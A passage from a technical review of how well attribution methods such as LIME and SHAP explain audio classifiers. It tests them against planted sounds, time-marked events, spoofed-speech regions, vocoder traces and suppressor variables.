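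A drop in log-odds can also be misleading. In one mixture, deleting the creak lowered the most accurate model's log-odds for "a door is creaking" by 0.75, but deleting the footsteps lowered them by 2.75. The model therefore gave the creaking door higher log-odds when the clip had only footsteps than when it had only the creak. Counting these cases too, 6.3% of the correct answers failed the test. Deleting a sound also makes the clip quieter, so the researchers repeated the test with the original loudness restored. The failure rate still rose from 5.2% to 8.0% when the other sounds were louder, compared with a rise from 4.9% to 8.4% without the adjustment.

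*TRACE* provides further evidence that models can ignore planted sounds. It edited synthetic scenes to change the correct answer, for example by inserting or removing an event. The most responsive of five audio-language models changed its answer in only 45.9% of these cases.

Researchers still have the clip from before the splice, so they can confirm a planted segment's influence by putting the original music back. This is a great advantage over ordinary masking, which needs an artificial fill such as silence or noise. It is best to restore each planted segment on its own and then all of them together, because restoring them only one at a time, like occlusion, misses segments that duplicate one another.

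### Vocals spliced into instrumental tracks

In 2020, Mishra and colleagues chose between kinds of replacement content for SoundLIME by testing them on clips with vocals inserted at a known point. Few excerpts of ordinary songs are only partly sung, so they built the clips from ccMixter, a collection of 50 songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks.

They took ten excerpts at random times from each song and divided each excerpt into ten segments. They then replaced three random segments of the instrumental mel-spectrogram with the same segments of the vocal one. Doing this four times per excerpt gave 2,000 clips, and they kept the 656 that the detector classified as containing singing. For each fill, SoundLIME listed the three segments with the largest positive weights. The table shows how often these matched the three vocal segments, with the rates for a random list in the last row.

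| Fill | All three match | At least two match |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt mean | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random list | 0.8% | 18.3% |

The mean is clearly ahead of zero only on the strict measure, where it leads by about ten percentage points, or roughly four standard errors if we treat the clips as independent. For at least two matches, it leads by 2.9 points (19 clips out of 656), or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because as many as 40 clips can come from the same song.

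All four fills did much better than chance. The paper reports that lists with no vocal segments were extremely rare. Assuming there were none, the average list contained about 2.2 vocal segments with the mean, 2.0 with zero or noise, and 1.7 with the minimum, compared with 0.9 for a random list. Someone who only wants to find most of the singing could therefore use the mean, zero or noise, but the choice among them matters more to someone who needs to find all of it.

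"Zero" here means an average level, so these results don't show that silence is a good fill. The fill closest to silence, the excerpt's minimum, did worst on both measures.

### Unfamiliar clips and no separate test

The spliced clips differ from the music the detector was trained on. In ordinary songs, instruments usually play along with the voice, but in these clips they stop whenever the voice starts. The change is also unnaturally abrupt, because neighbouring frames overlap and share most of their sound in a real recording but share none at the edge of a spliced segment.

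The detector found 92.5% of the singing in the Jamendo test songs but detected singing in only 33% of the spliced clips. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar input also made the explanations less accurate, because SoundLIME depends on the detector's outputs.

The position of the voice may be another reason. The detector's output refers only to the centre of the clip. With three random segments out of ten, the voice covers the central frame in 30% of clips, which is close to the 33% that the detector accepted. The paper doesn't report where the voice was in the accepted clips, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, it affects the results in two ways:

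- The positions in the 656 clips are no longer random. An explanation that always named the central segment and two others at random would match at least two vocal segments in 42% of clips, instead of 18%.
- A voice near the edge of a clip may hardly affect the output. An accurate explanation could then leave it out, which would help explain why two matches were so common and three so much rarer.

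The sixth step of the procedure could settle this, but the paper doesn't describe carrying out such a check. Researchers would put the instrumental music back into one vocal segment at a time and drop the segment if this left the output unchanged. This would also remove segments that fall between sung phrases, where the vocal track is silent.

Mixing the voice with the instruments, instead of replacing them, would make the clips more familiar to the detector. Researchers could add the voice to the instrumental waveform for three tenths of the clip and then compute the spectrogram. To remove the voice, they would leave out the vocal track, much as Zhang, Li and Du deleted single sounds from their mixtures.

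Mishra and colleagues also used the same 656 clips to choose the best of four fills and to report its accuracy, and a score chosen this way tends to be partly luck. The ten-point lead on the strict measure is probably too large to be only luck, but the 2.9-point lead may not be. A better design would choose the fill on 25 of the songs and test it on the other 25, splitting by song because clips from one song resemble each other. Even then, the result would apply only to spliced clips, and the best fill for ordinary songs might be different.

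### Small alterations in known blocks

Neural networks often change their answer after a tiny, carefully computed alteration of the input, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In 2021, Praher and colleagues used alterations that people would hardly notice to make a singing detector report singing where there was none, or miss singing that was there. The detector was a close successor of Schlüter and Grill's network. The group then used LIME to explain the wrong answers and checked whether it pointed to the alterations that caused them.

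Each explanation used 8,192 masks on a spectrogram divided into 20 blocks, five in time by four in frequency. The tests covered 320 clips with alterations computed for the waveform and another 320 with alterations computed for the spectrogram.

As a first check, they drew symbols on the spectrograms of instrumental clips until the detector detected singing. In the examples shown, LIME's top three blocks matched the drawings. The small alterations were much harder to find.

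These alterations could extend over the whole spectrogram, so there was no single correct explanation. The researchers therefore added to the original clip only the parts of the alteration in the blocks LIME had selected. If LIME had found the cause, this partial alteration should also flip the detector's answer. They compared LIME's selection with the same number of blocks chosen by the size of the alteration. The table gives the share of clips in which the answer flipped.

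| Change in the answer | Alteration computed for | LIME's top three blocks | All blocks with positive LIME weights | Same number of blocks, chosen by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

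The low rates for three blocks are not conclusive by themselves, because in some clips no three blocks may be enough to flip the answer. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they use equal numbers of blocks, and choosing by size flipped the answer more often in every row. Choosing this way requires knowing the alteration, so a user could not do it in practice, but the result shows that better selections existed.

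The next experiment had a more definite correct answer. The researchers kept the alterations only in the one, three or five blocks where they were largest, and used only clips in which these were enough to flip the model's prediction. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, reports that this left 52, 146 and 215 clips, respectively. The researchers then had LIME select the same number of blocks.

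When one block was altered, LIME identified it in less than half of the clips. When three or five were altered, it rarely found them all and sometimes found none. A random guess at a single block would be right 5% of the time, so a rate somewhat below half can still be far better than chance, but it is too low for anyone who needs to rely on an individual explanation.

A user could not tell good explanations from bad ones by the fidelity score that LIME's software reports, which measures how well the linear surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on masked clips. On average, this score was only slightly higher when LIME had found the altered block than when it had missed it, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

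Praher and colleagues also tried zero, the minimum and the mean as fills. They write that the results "appeared similar" and report figures only for the mean.

### Why the two studies differ

The fill may have mattered in one study and not in the other for several reasons. Praher and colleagues made only a preliminary comparison and did not include noise. Two of their three fills, zero and the mean, are also similar in a normalised spectrogram. A real difference would have been hard to detect in the single-block test, because with 52 clips, a ten-point gap between two fills is only about one standard error. LIME may also have missed most of the alterations for some other reason, in which case changing the fill would not have helped.

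One such reason is that LIME and the test ask different questions. LIME compares each block with the fill, whereas the researchers wanted to know what had changed from the original clip. For example, suppose the log-odds of singing are the sum of contributions from all blocks, and a block covered by the fill contributes nothing:

| | Original clip | Altered clip | Score relative to the fill | Score relative to the original clip |
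|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A, a violin | +2.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Block B, which the researchers alter | −0.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| All other blocks | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.0 | +0.5 | | |

The alteration turns "no singing" into "singing". LIME ranks block A first, which is correct relative to the fill because the violin in block A contributes more to the answer than block B does. The test counts this as an error because only block B was altered.

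If LIME used the original clip as its fill, it would pass the single-block test every time, because masking an unaltered block would change nothing and only the altered block could receive a weight. LIME may therefore describe the detector correctly even when it fails the test. But the failures show that users often can't learn from LIME with an ordinary fill why this detector made a mistake, and they normally have no unaltered copy to compare with.

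A spliced voice replaces everything in a segment and probably contributes far more to the output than the instrumental segments around it. The vocal segments should therefore rank highest whether the comparison is with the fill or with the original music. This may be the main reason SoundLIME did so much better with the spliced vocals.

Results on images also vary with the set-up. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) made 608 images, each a photograph altered in only one region. LIME located the region better than two gradient-based methods, and all three did clearly better than chance. But LIME selects whole patches, which suits an alteration confined to one connected region.

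Hoedt and colleagues therefore allowed the alterations to cover the whole image and averaged the gradient-based scores over the same segments that LIME used. On five image classifiers, LIME generally did at least as well as choosing segments by the size of the alteration, unlike in audio. For a ResNet-50, the alterations in LIME's top three segments flipped 44.7% of answers when the segments followed the contours of the picture, but only 17.5% when they were rectangles. Part of this gap arises because each image had about 11 contoured segments but 16 rectangles, so three contoured segments covered more of the image.

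### Causes that depend on their surroundings

When a single altered block flips the answer, we know that it makes the difference in that clip, though it might not in another. Göpfert and colleagues point out that the network uses the entire image, so pixels outside the altered region can still contribute to the new answer.

Suppose a detector reports singing only when it finds a steady pitch in one block and vibrato in another, so that its output is $x_1x_2$. The original clip has the pitch ($x_1=1$) but no vibrato ($x_2=0$), and adding the vibrato raises the output from 0 to 1. If the fill removes both features, Shapley values give each block ½, even though only the second was altered. If the fill comes from the original clip instead, the second block gets the whole score of 1. The pitch was already there, so it didn't change the output, but the vibrato would have had no effect without it.

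Moving the planted part to other clips would show how much its effect depends on its surroundings. Zhang, Li and Du did something similar by pairing each of their 192 target sounds with five new sets of background sounds. Among answers that were correct with both the old and the new backgrounds, almost the same share failed their test (10.8% and 10.6%), so the failures were not due to a few unlucky combinations. An altered block that flipped the answer in many clips could reasonably be called a cause in its own right. If it worked in only one clip, the cause would be the combination of the block and its surroundings, and an explanation that also highlighted other blocks would be partly right.

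### How far to trust LIME

LIME has been most reliable when the cause was large and easy to remove cleanly. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, trained networks to tell guitar from piano using mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. When they reversed this pairing for testing, one version's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 12.6%, so the networks were relying on the drums.

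The researchers then applied LIME to whole instrument tracks instead of blocks of a spectrogram. When the networks labeled the reversed mixes "guitar", LIME ranked the drums first in more than 99% of cases. This was easier than finding one block in 20, because each mix had only a few tracks. Removing a track also needs no fill, since the other instruments keep playing, and the networks had already been trained on mixes without drums.

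More recent tests use newer models and longer recordings. *TRACE* places isolated sounds at known times in ten-second scenes and masks half a second at a time with zeros. In all five models tested, the sounds relevant to the question received on average 9 to 15 percentage points more of the attribution than their duration would predict. *TRACE* states that its results may depend on the fill, which it did not vary. Bolaños and colleagues compared different fills, using recordings with marked events such as drum sounds, and some of their tuned explanations were close to perfect.

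## Recordings whose events or edits are marked in time

When researchers splice a sound into a recording, they know exactly where it is, but the resulting clip can be unlike the model's training data. Ordinary recordings avoid this problem, and researchers can use them if someone has marked when each event starts and ends. They then have to assume that the segments that influence the model's detection of an event lie within its marked times.

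In their 2025 benchmark, Bolaños and colleagues assume that nothing outside the marked region matters to the model and that everything inside it does. They consider the first assumption reasonable for the tasks they chose, but the second unlikely to hold exactly.

The first claim fails when a model has learned a shortcut. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained classifiers on AudioSet clips in which one class of sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They then tested each classifier on target clips with and without the accompanying sound.

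| Target | Accompanying sound in training | Recall with it | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

These figures average the recall for the target class and the recall for all other clips. The other clips were the same in both tests, so only the target class's recall changed, and it fell twice as much as the average. For liquid sounds, it fell by 54 percentage points, or about 27 of the 50 test clips.

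The target clips differed between the two tests, so some may have been easier. Classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds provide a check. They did equally well on liquid clips with and without speech (0.829), so the shortcut probably caused that drop. But they did better by 0.083 on bird clips with wind than on those without, so the shortcut may explain only about half of the drop for birds.

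A correct explanation of the applause classifier would often highlight laughter, and a test based on the applause annotations would count that as an error. The researchers' explanations did highlight such sounds. The researchers kept the most important tenth of each clip, had six audio-language models describe it, and used a language model to list the recurring sounds. The lists included laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids, but only "continuous sound" for wind. The list for dogs, a class whose recall had not fallen, did not include a clock.

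### The benchmark

The 2025 benchmark covers five tasks:

| Recordings | Task | Source of the time marks | Clips explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Detect the word "little" | Alignment software | 50 |
| AudioSet | Detect speech | Human annotators | 71 |
| AudioSet | Detect music | Human annotators | 52 |
| AudioSet | Detect a dog | Human annotators | 44 |
| Generated drum sequences | Count the kick drums | Known from construction | 50 |

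To detect the keyword, Bolaños and colleagues trained a small network on top of wav2vec 2.0, an existing speech model trained on unlabelled recordings. They used 500 utterances with the word and 500 without, and the network reached 82% accuracy. For the AudioSet tasks, they used three of the 527 outputs of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST).

Each drum sequence joins ten hits (kicks, snares, toms or cymbals), with zero to five kicks at random positions. A network trained on 4,000 sequences counted the kicks correctly in 97% of cases.

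To make the assumption more likely to hold, the researchers explained only clips that contained the event and that the model classified correctly. For AudioSet, they also required the event's score to be in the top half.

Each explanation used 3,000 masks, divided about equally among nine combinations of gap length and masked share. The researchers compared three surrogate models, each with zeros and with noise as the fill:

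- **Linear regression.** This is LIME without its weighting of masks and its limit on the weights, neither of which had affected the results. The weighting could hardly have mattered, because every mask kept roughly 60 to 80% of the clip. With the settings of Praher and colleagues, the weights would range only from about 0.44 to 0.84.
- **A version of Kernel SHAP.** The researchers dropped the requirement that the surrogate match the model's output for the fully masked clip, because it made the results much worse. Without it, the scores need not add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, so they are no longer proper estimates of Shapley values.
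- **A random forest.** A segment's score is the total improvement in fit from the branches that use it. This score is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for the event from evidence against it.

The measure was AUC, averaged over clips. All six combinations scored well above chance (0.5) on every task, and the random forest was the best surrogate on all five. The researchers take this as a sign that linear models can't represent how segments interact. Linear models might fail on the drum task, for example, because covering any one of three kicks already makes "three" the wrong answer, so covering a second doesn't change whether that answer is right.

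For the keyword, every combination had an average AUC of almost 1. The researchers conclude that the network needs the whole word to distinguish it from all others. They also suggest using such explanations to find when events occur in recordings that are labeled only as a whole, since annotating times by hand is expensive.

### Why the better fill varied

Noise gave better explanations than zeros for the drums but worse ones for all three AudioSet tasks. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the best fill may depend on the model, because all three AudioSet tasks used AST. But they tested no other model on AudioSet and did not test AST on drums, so the difference could come from either the model or the recordings. Training the drum network's architecture on AudioSet events would help to separate the two.

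The AudioSet result also shows that a model's response to a fully masked clip is not enough to determine which fill to use. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that AST labelled fully silent clips "Silence", but in the AudioSet result, silence worked better than noise when it covered only 20 to 40% of a clip.

The blind spot may be one reason for the drum result. A drum hit fades quickly, so the end of a marked kick is almost silent. Replacing those segments with noise would change them, but replacing them with zeros changes almost nothing, so with zeros they would get low scores and count as misses.

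This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because noise remained ahead in the test with shortened annotations. When the researchers scored only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick, the best method's AUC was very close to 1, but the order of the six combinations stayed the same. However, the omitted segments counted as neither true nor false, so methods were not penalized for wrongly highlighting them.

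The loudness of the noise may matter too. It varied at random between a tenth of the dataset's average level and the full average, so in a quiet clip some of the gaps would have been louder than the event. The comparison is between silence and this mixture of noise levels, and a fixed, softer noise might rank differently.

### A faithfulness score that disagreed

Time marks take a lot of work to produce, so the researchers checked whether a faithfulness score could replace them. They masked the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of segments in each explanation and measured how far the model's score fell. At all five percentages, the faithfulness scores followed a very different pattern from AUC. For the drums, the faithfulness score ranked the Kernel SHAP version first, while AUC ranked it last.

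Bolaños and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can score higher on faithfulness for highlighting inputs that carry no information about the class but help the model cancel noise. The random forest's importance scores are also unsigned, which may have contributed. If masking a segment raises the model's score, the forest still ranks that segment as important, while the linear methods would rank it last. Masking the segment early then makes the forest look less faithful.

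AUC is the more credible measure for the drums, because the researchers know where the kicks are and a network that counts them correctly 97% of the time must be responding to them. The case for AUC is weaker on AudioSet, because AST might use sounds that usually accompany speech or dogs.

### Coughs added to happy speech

The researchers also created a deliberate shortcut in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional speech, by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" utterance and in no others. The coughs came from a set of 40, with the silences removed. A network trained on the original speech separated happy utterances from the rest with an AUC of 0.761 (here AUC measures the classifier, not the explanation). With the coughs, this rose to 0.943.

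The random forest with zeros as the fill then located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A user who didn't know about the coughs would probably have noticed the problem after listening to a few highlighted passages.

A loud cough might attract high scores regardless of what the network had learned. To check this, the researchers explained the same clip using the network trained on the original speech. The highest scores fell on the word "great", with smaller peaks on "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The cough still received some importance, possibly because the network's training data contained few coughs. So the explanation depended on the network, at least in this clip. Reporting how well the original network's explanations locate the coughs in all the clips would show how much of the 0.92 comes from the shortcut.

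### Partly faked speech

Recordings with synthetic passages also come with time marks. The main collection is PartialSpoof, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*. Their software replaced stretches of genuine speech with synthetic speech of similar length in the same speaker's voice, or the reverse. It first set all recordings to the same level, then searched the pauses around each stretch for the best joining points and blended the two waveforms there (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures*). The software ignored the meaning of the words, so the results only approximate what a forger would make.

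In January 2025, Grinberg and colleagues used these recordings to test four explanation methods on a detector with a 6.6% error rate on PartialSpoof. Grad-CAM multiplies the activity in one layer of the network by its gradient. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline, much like expected gradients. DeepSHAP passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The researchers' own method, GATR, weights the network's attention maps by their gradients and combines them. These maps record how strongly each moment draws on every other.

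The table gives the share of the total score that fell on synthetic speech (relevance mass) and the share of the top-ranked moments that were synthetic (rank accuracy).

| Method | Baseline | Relevance mass | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | None | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | Zeros | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 20 genuine recordings | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | None | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | | about 0.42 | about 0.42 |

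The last row comes from the 2021 description of the database, not from the study. In that description, the 63,882 partly faked test recordings are 41.97% synthetic on average, ranging from 0.23% to 99.81%. This average agrees with the 41% implied by the study's RCQs. The 2022 paper gives a lower figure, 38.46%, because it includes the wholly genuine recordings. Excluding them by duration raises the figure to about 43%. Using 38.46% as the chance level would wrongly suggest that all four methods beat chance.

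Grinberg and colleagues write that every method except GradientSHAP gave high importance to the synthetic regions. But by relevance mass, Grad-CAM is at chance and the best method, DeepSHAP, is only three points above chance, which corresponds to an RCQ of about +7% before rescaling. GATR's rank accuracy of 0.51 is the only clear success, but is still far from accurate localisation.

These low scores don't prove that the explanations are wrong, because a detector may respond to the joins instead of the synthetic speech. For a detector trained on PartialSpoof, *WeDefense* reports an RCQ of +60% for the joins, +41% for genuine pauses and +36% for synthetic pauses, but −12% for synthetic speech. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* reports that, for a similar detector, the joins had an RCQ of +25% across all partly faked recordings but −10% in those the detector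 mistook for genuine.

The detector in the January study was trained on recordings that were either entirely genuine or entirely fake, so it had less opportunity to learn about the joins between genuine and fake speech. The synthetic regions are a fairer proxy for the evidence it used, but nobody replaced them with the original speech to confirm that they influenced its output.

### Speech or silence

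The same study found that the methods disagreed about whether the detector relied on speech or on pauses. For one genuine recording, GradientSHAP highlighted the speech and DeepSHAP mainly the pauses. The methods also disagreed with one another across the ASVspoof 2019 test set, a standard collection of genuine and fake speech.

The baselines could explain this. GradientSHAP's baseline was silence (a waveform of zeros). Pauses in a clean recording are close to that baseline, so their scores must be close to zero even if the detector relies on them. DeepSHAP compared each recording with 20 genuine recordings, which often have speech where the first has a pause, so a pause could receive a high score.

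But the study changed the baseline along with the method, and the two methods also calculate their scores differently. The choice of method alone can reverse the result: on genuine recordings, Grad-CAM favoured speech while GATR favoured pauses, and neither uses a baseline. Running GradientSHAP with the genuine recordings as its baseline and DeepSHAP with zeros would show how much of the difference between their results comes from the baseline.

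GradientSHAP also did best when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring moments with noise. The detector's error rate on ASVspoof 2019, averaged over different amounts of masking, rose to 24%, compared with 10 to 15% for the other methods. Yet GradientSHAP had the lowest overlap with the synthetic speech. The two tests used different recordings, but the contrast resembles the one for the drums. A method that highlights loud speech would do well in a masking test if covering loud speech with noise disrupts the detector regardless of the recording.

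### Real recordings and their vocoded copies

A vocoder is the part of a speech generator that turns a spectrogram into a waveform. Researchers can feed it the spectrogram of a real recording and get a copy with the same words, voice and timing. Any differences between the copy and the original are traces of the vocoder. In *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used these differences as ground truth in time and frequency.

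They smoothed both spectrograms, calculated the relative difference in each cell, and marked the largest 5%:

$$\frac{|G(M_{\text{copy}})-G(M_{\text{real}})|}{|G(M_{\text{real}})|}>\tau$$

$M$ is the strength of a cell, $G$ is the smoothing, and $\tau$ is the threshold that only 5% of cells exceed. The division prevents the strong low frequencies from dominating, but it favours quiet cells. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as 200%, while a change from 10 to 12 counts as 20%.

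The researchers compared three standard methods with two of their own on two collections of vocoded speech, VocV4 and LibriSeVoc. The third standard method, AttnLRP, passes the output back through a transformer layer by layer, and they tuned its settings to match the ground truth. Their own methods, ADDSegDiff and SpecSegDiff, are diffusion models that turn random noise into a map of the suspicious cells. They trained both on the ground truth. ADDSegDiff receives the detector's internal features, and SpecSegDiff receives only the spectrogram.

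| Method | IoU on VocV4 | IoU on LibriSeVoc |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| AttnLRP | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| ADDSegDiff | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| SpecSegDiff | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Random 5% of cells | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The chance level in the last row follows from the 5% threshold and assumes that each method also selects 5% of the cells. The standard methods perform close to this level. In the two examples shown, their maps looked alike for copies of one recording made by two different vocoders, although the traces were in different places. The researchers suggest that these methods highlight the content of the speech rather than the traces.

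SpecSegDiff has the best overlap on VocV4. It finds traces of vocoders, which is useful for forensic work, but it uses no information from the detector, so it can't explain why a particular detector classified a recording as fake. Its high score shows that this ground truth marks where the audio changed, and a detector may respond to only some of those changes.

Grinberg and colleagues argue that the detector uses the marked regions, because ADDSegDiff could predict them from the detector's features. This doesn't follow, since the features come from a large speech model and contain much more information than the final decision needs. Information about the marked regions could be present in them without affecting that decision.

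The faithfulness test is more informative, and its fill is unusually good. It kept the vocoded sound where a map was high and used the real recording everywhere else. If the map covers what the detector responds to, the detector should still classify the result as fake. With ADDSegDiff's maps, the classification stayed the same for 31% of the VocV4 recordings, compared with 3 to 8% for the standard methods. On LibriSeVoc, ADDSegDiff reached only 10%, slightly below GradientSHAP's 12%. Either the maps miss much of the evidence or the detector needs more of it than 5% of the cells can provide. Running the same test on the ground-truth regions would show whether they are enough for the detector to classify a recording as fake.

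In cells where a map's value lies between 0 and 1, the test averages the phases of the two recordings. This is a flaw because phases are angles, and averaging 179° and −179° gives 0°, although both angles are close to 180°. These cells could contain distortions that come from neither recording.

The zero baseline is also a problem here. The researchers describe GradientSHAP's set-up as identical to that of earlier studies, with zeros as the baseline. In the January study, the zeros were a silent waveform, but here the methods work on a log-scaled spectrogram, where zero stands for a strength of one. If the zeros go in at that stage, GradientSHAP compares the recording with a constant sound in every cell. Its poor result is then weak evidence of how it would perform with silence or, better still, the real recording as the baseline.

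In *GRIDEX*, Do, Wu and colleagues (2026) reuse this ground truth to train a model that describes suspicious regions in words. They caution that people may not notice even a large difference. They also divided each VocV4 spectrogram into 16 blocks and compared the three most altered blocks across recordings. Two random choices of three blocks would have an average IoU of 0.12. The average was 0.43 for recordings from the vocoder HiFiGAN and 0.39 for WaveGlow, but only about 0.2 for the other two vocoders. Using the top three blocks from another HiFiGAN recording as the answer would therefore give an average IoU of 0.43 at this coarse scale, so a fair test should include that baseline.

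Paired recordings are also available only for vocoders. A complete text-to-speech system would change the timing and melody of the speech, so subtracting the spectrograms would pick up those differences too.

### Checking explanations by masking

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) had no time marks for the influential segments and tested their explanations by altering the features or the audio. They applied integrated gradients to three detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, which all build on the speech model WavLM. WavLM converts every 20 milliseconds of sound into lists of numbers. The baseline was the average of these numbers over all genuine training speech, repeated at every time step.

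They rejected zeros because WavLM produces nothing like them, and noise because it is a meaningless reference for speech. They also rejected an average that included fake speech, because it could hide the traces they wanted to find. They go too far in claiming that their choice ensures the scores strictly isolate the traces of faking, because a genuine recording also differs from the average in its speaker, words and pauses.

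Three researchers spent about 40 hours in total examining the highest-scoring regions in 100 recordings. They concluded that AASIST mostly uses pauses and background sound, CA-MHFA uses short speech sounds such as "s", and SLS uses word boundaries and the overall spectrum. All three models had the same kind of baseline, so the baseline can't be the only reason for these differences.

To test the conclusions, the researchers altered the full test set in four ways and measured the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

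| Alteration | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Pauses replaced | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loud speech sounds replaced | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |
| 1,000–1,600 Hz reduced | 4.53% | 5.55% | 4.53% |
| Loud peaks reduced, everything amplified | 6.78% | 7.67% | 7.32% |

Staněk and colleagues filled the pauses with a mix of 90% average genuine silence and 10% original features. They emphasise that AASIST then accepted 99.99% of fakes at its old threshold, and they take this as direct confirmation that it relies on pauses. The result shows that pauses strongly affect its output, but its equal error rate rose by only one point, so with a new threshold it could still separate fake from genuine speech almost as well as before. The fill moved nearly all scores towards "genuine", as we would expect from missingness bias when the fill is typical of genuine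 speech.

The result for loud speech sounds is harder to reconcile with the explanations. When the researchers replaced these sounds with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours, CA-MHFA, which supposedly relies on speech sounds, was unaffected, while AASIST's error rate more than quadrupled. They suggest that CA-MHFA switched to the remaining consonants and word boundaries, and that AASIST treated the smoothing as a sign of faking. If so, AASIST should mainly have rejected more genuine speech. At the old threshold, its false rejections rose from 4% to 9%, but its false acceptances of fakes rose from 4% to 22%.

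Two further runs would make the test more conclusive. One would mask equally long stretches at random positions, to show how much damage the fill does by itself. The other would replace the pauses with average silence from fake recordings. If AASIST responds to the kind of silence, its scores should then move towards "fake".

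## Synthetic images and tables, and models built to use known features

Researchers who generate their own images or tables decide exactly what determines each label. But they still have to train a model on the data, and the model may learn to use something else.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a four-feature example. The label depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can therefore be very accurate using only C and D. An explanation that highlights C and D describes this model correctly, but a test based on how the labels were made would count it as wrong.

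*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in a neural network trained on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left, and the other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right. The network classified both images correctly. It was also right when shown only the outer objects, but it gave the same answer for both central objects when shown only those, so it had learned to ignore them. The experiment shows that a perfectly accurate network can ignore a planted feature, but two training images are an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often this happens with larger datasets.

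Many equally accurate models can use different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. This can happen even within a single object, because a network might recognise a square by its corners alone. Tjoa and Guan's synthetic cell images have a related problem. Some of the round cells contain a bar and others are plain, so the absence of a bar is part of the evidence for a plain cell, but no highlighted region can show that absence. Their reference map for the plain cell emphasises its border, although the cells with a bar have a border too.

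*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two meanings of ground truth: the features responsible for the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's output. These can differ even for the best possible model.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose two microphones record a stage. Microphone 1 picks up a singer and an air conditioner, while microphone 2 picks up only the air conditioner. Let $s$ be 1 when someone is singing and −1 when nobody is, and let $d$ be the noise at that moment:

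$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best model subtracts one signal from the other, and its output, $f=x_1-x_2=s$, is always right. The signal from microphone 2 alone contains no information about the singing, but the model needs it to remove the noise. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations to point out that the weights, 1 and −1, make the two features look equally important.

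In practice, the noise in the two features is rarely identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, let the noise have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation $c$. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

One of their illustrations uses variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. With these values, $x_1$ alone gives the right answer 87% of the time, $x_2$ alone 50%, and the two together 97%. The weights are almost equal in size.

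Wilming and colleagues warn that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. That ratio depends on the features' units. Measured by the typical variation of $w_ix_i$, which does not depend on units, the suppressor always contributes less than the informative feature. In the illustration, it contributes about half as much as $x_1$.

Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. In photographs, overall lighting could play the same role.

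### Should an explanation highlight the suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, an attribution method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature has a statistical association with the label, because people read a high score as a sign of such an association. A doctor who sees "age" highlighted may reject a good model, or start to believe that age affects the disease. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, an auditor may conclude that the model discriminates, when it might be using sex to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. A watermark that acts only as a suppressor could receive a high score without being a shortcut to the label.

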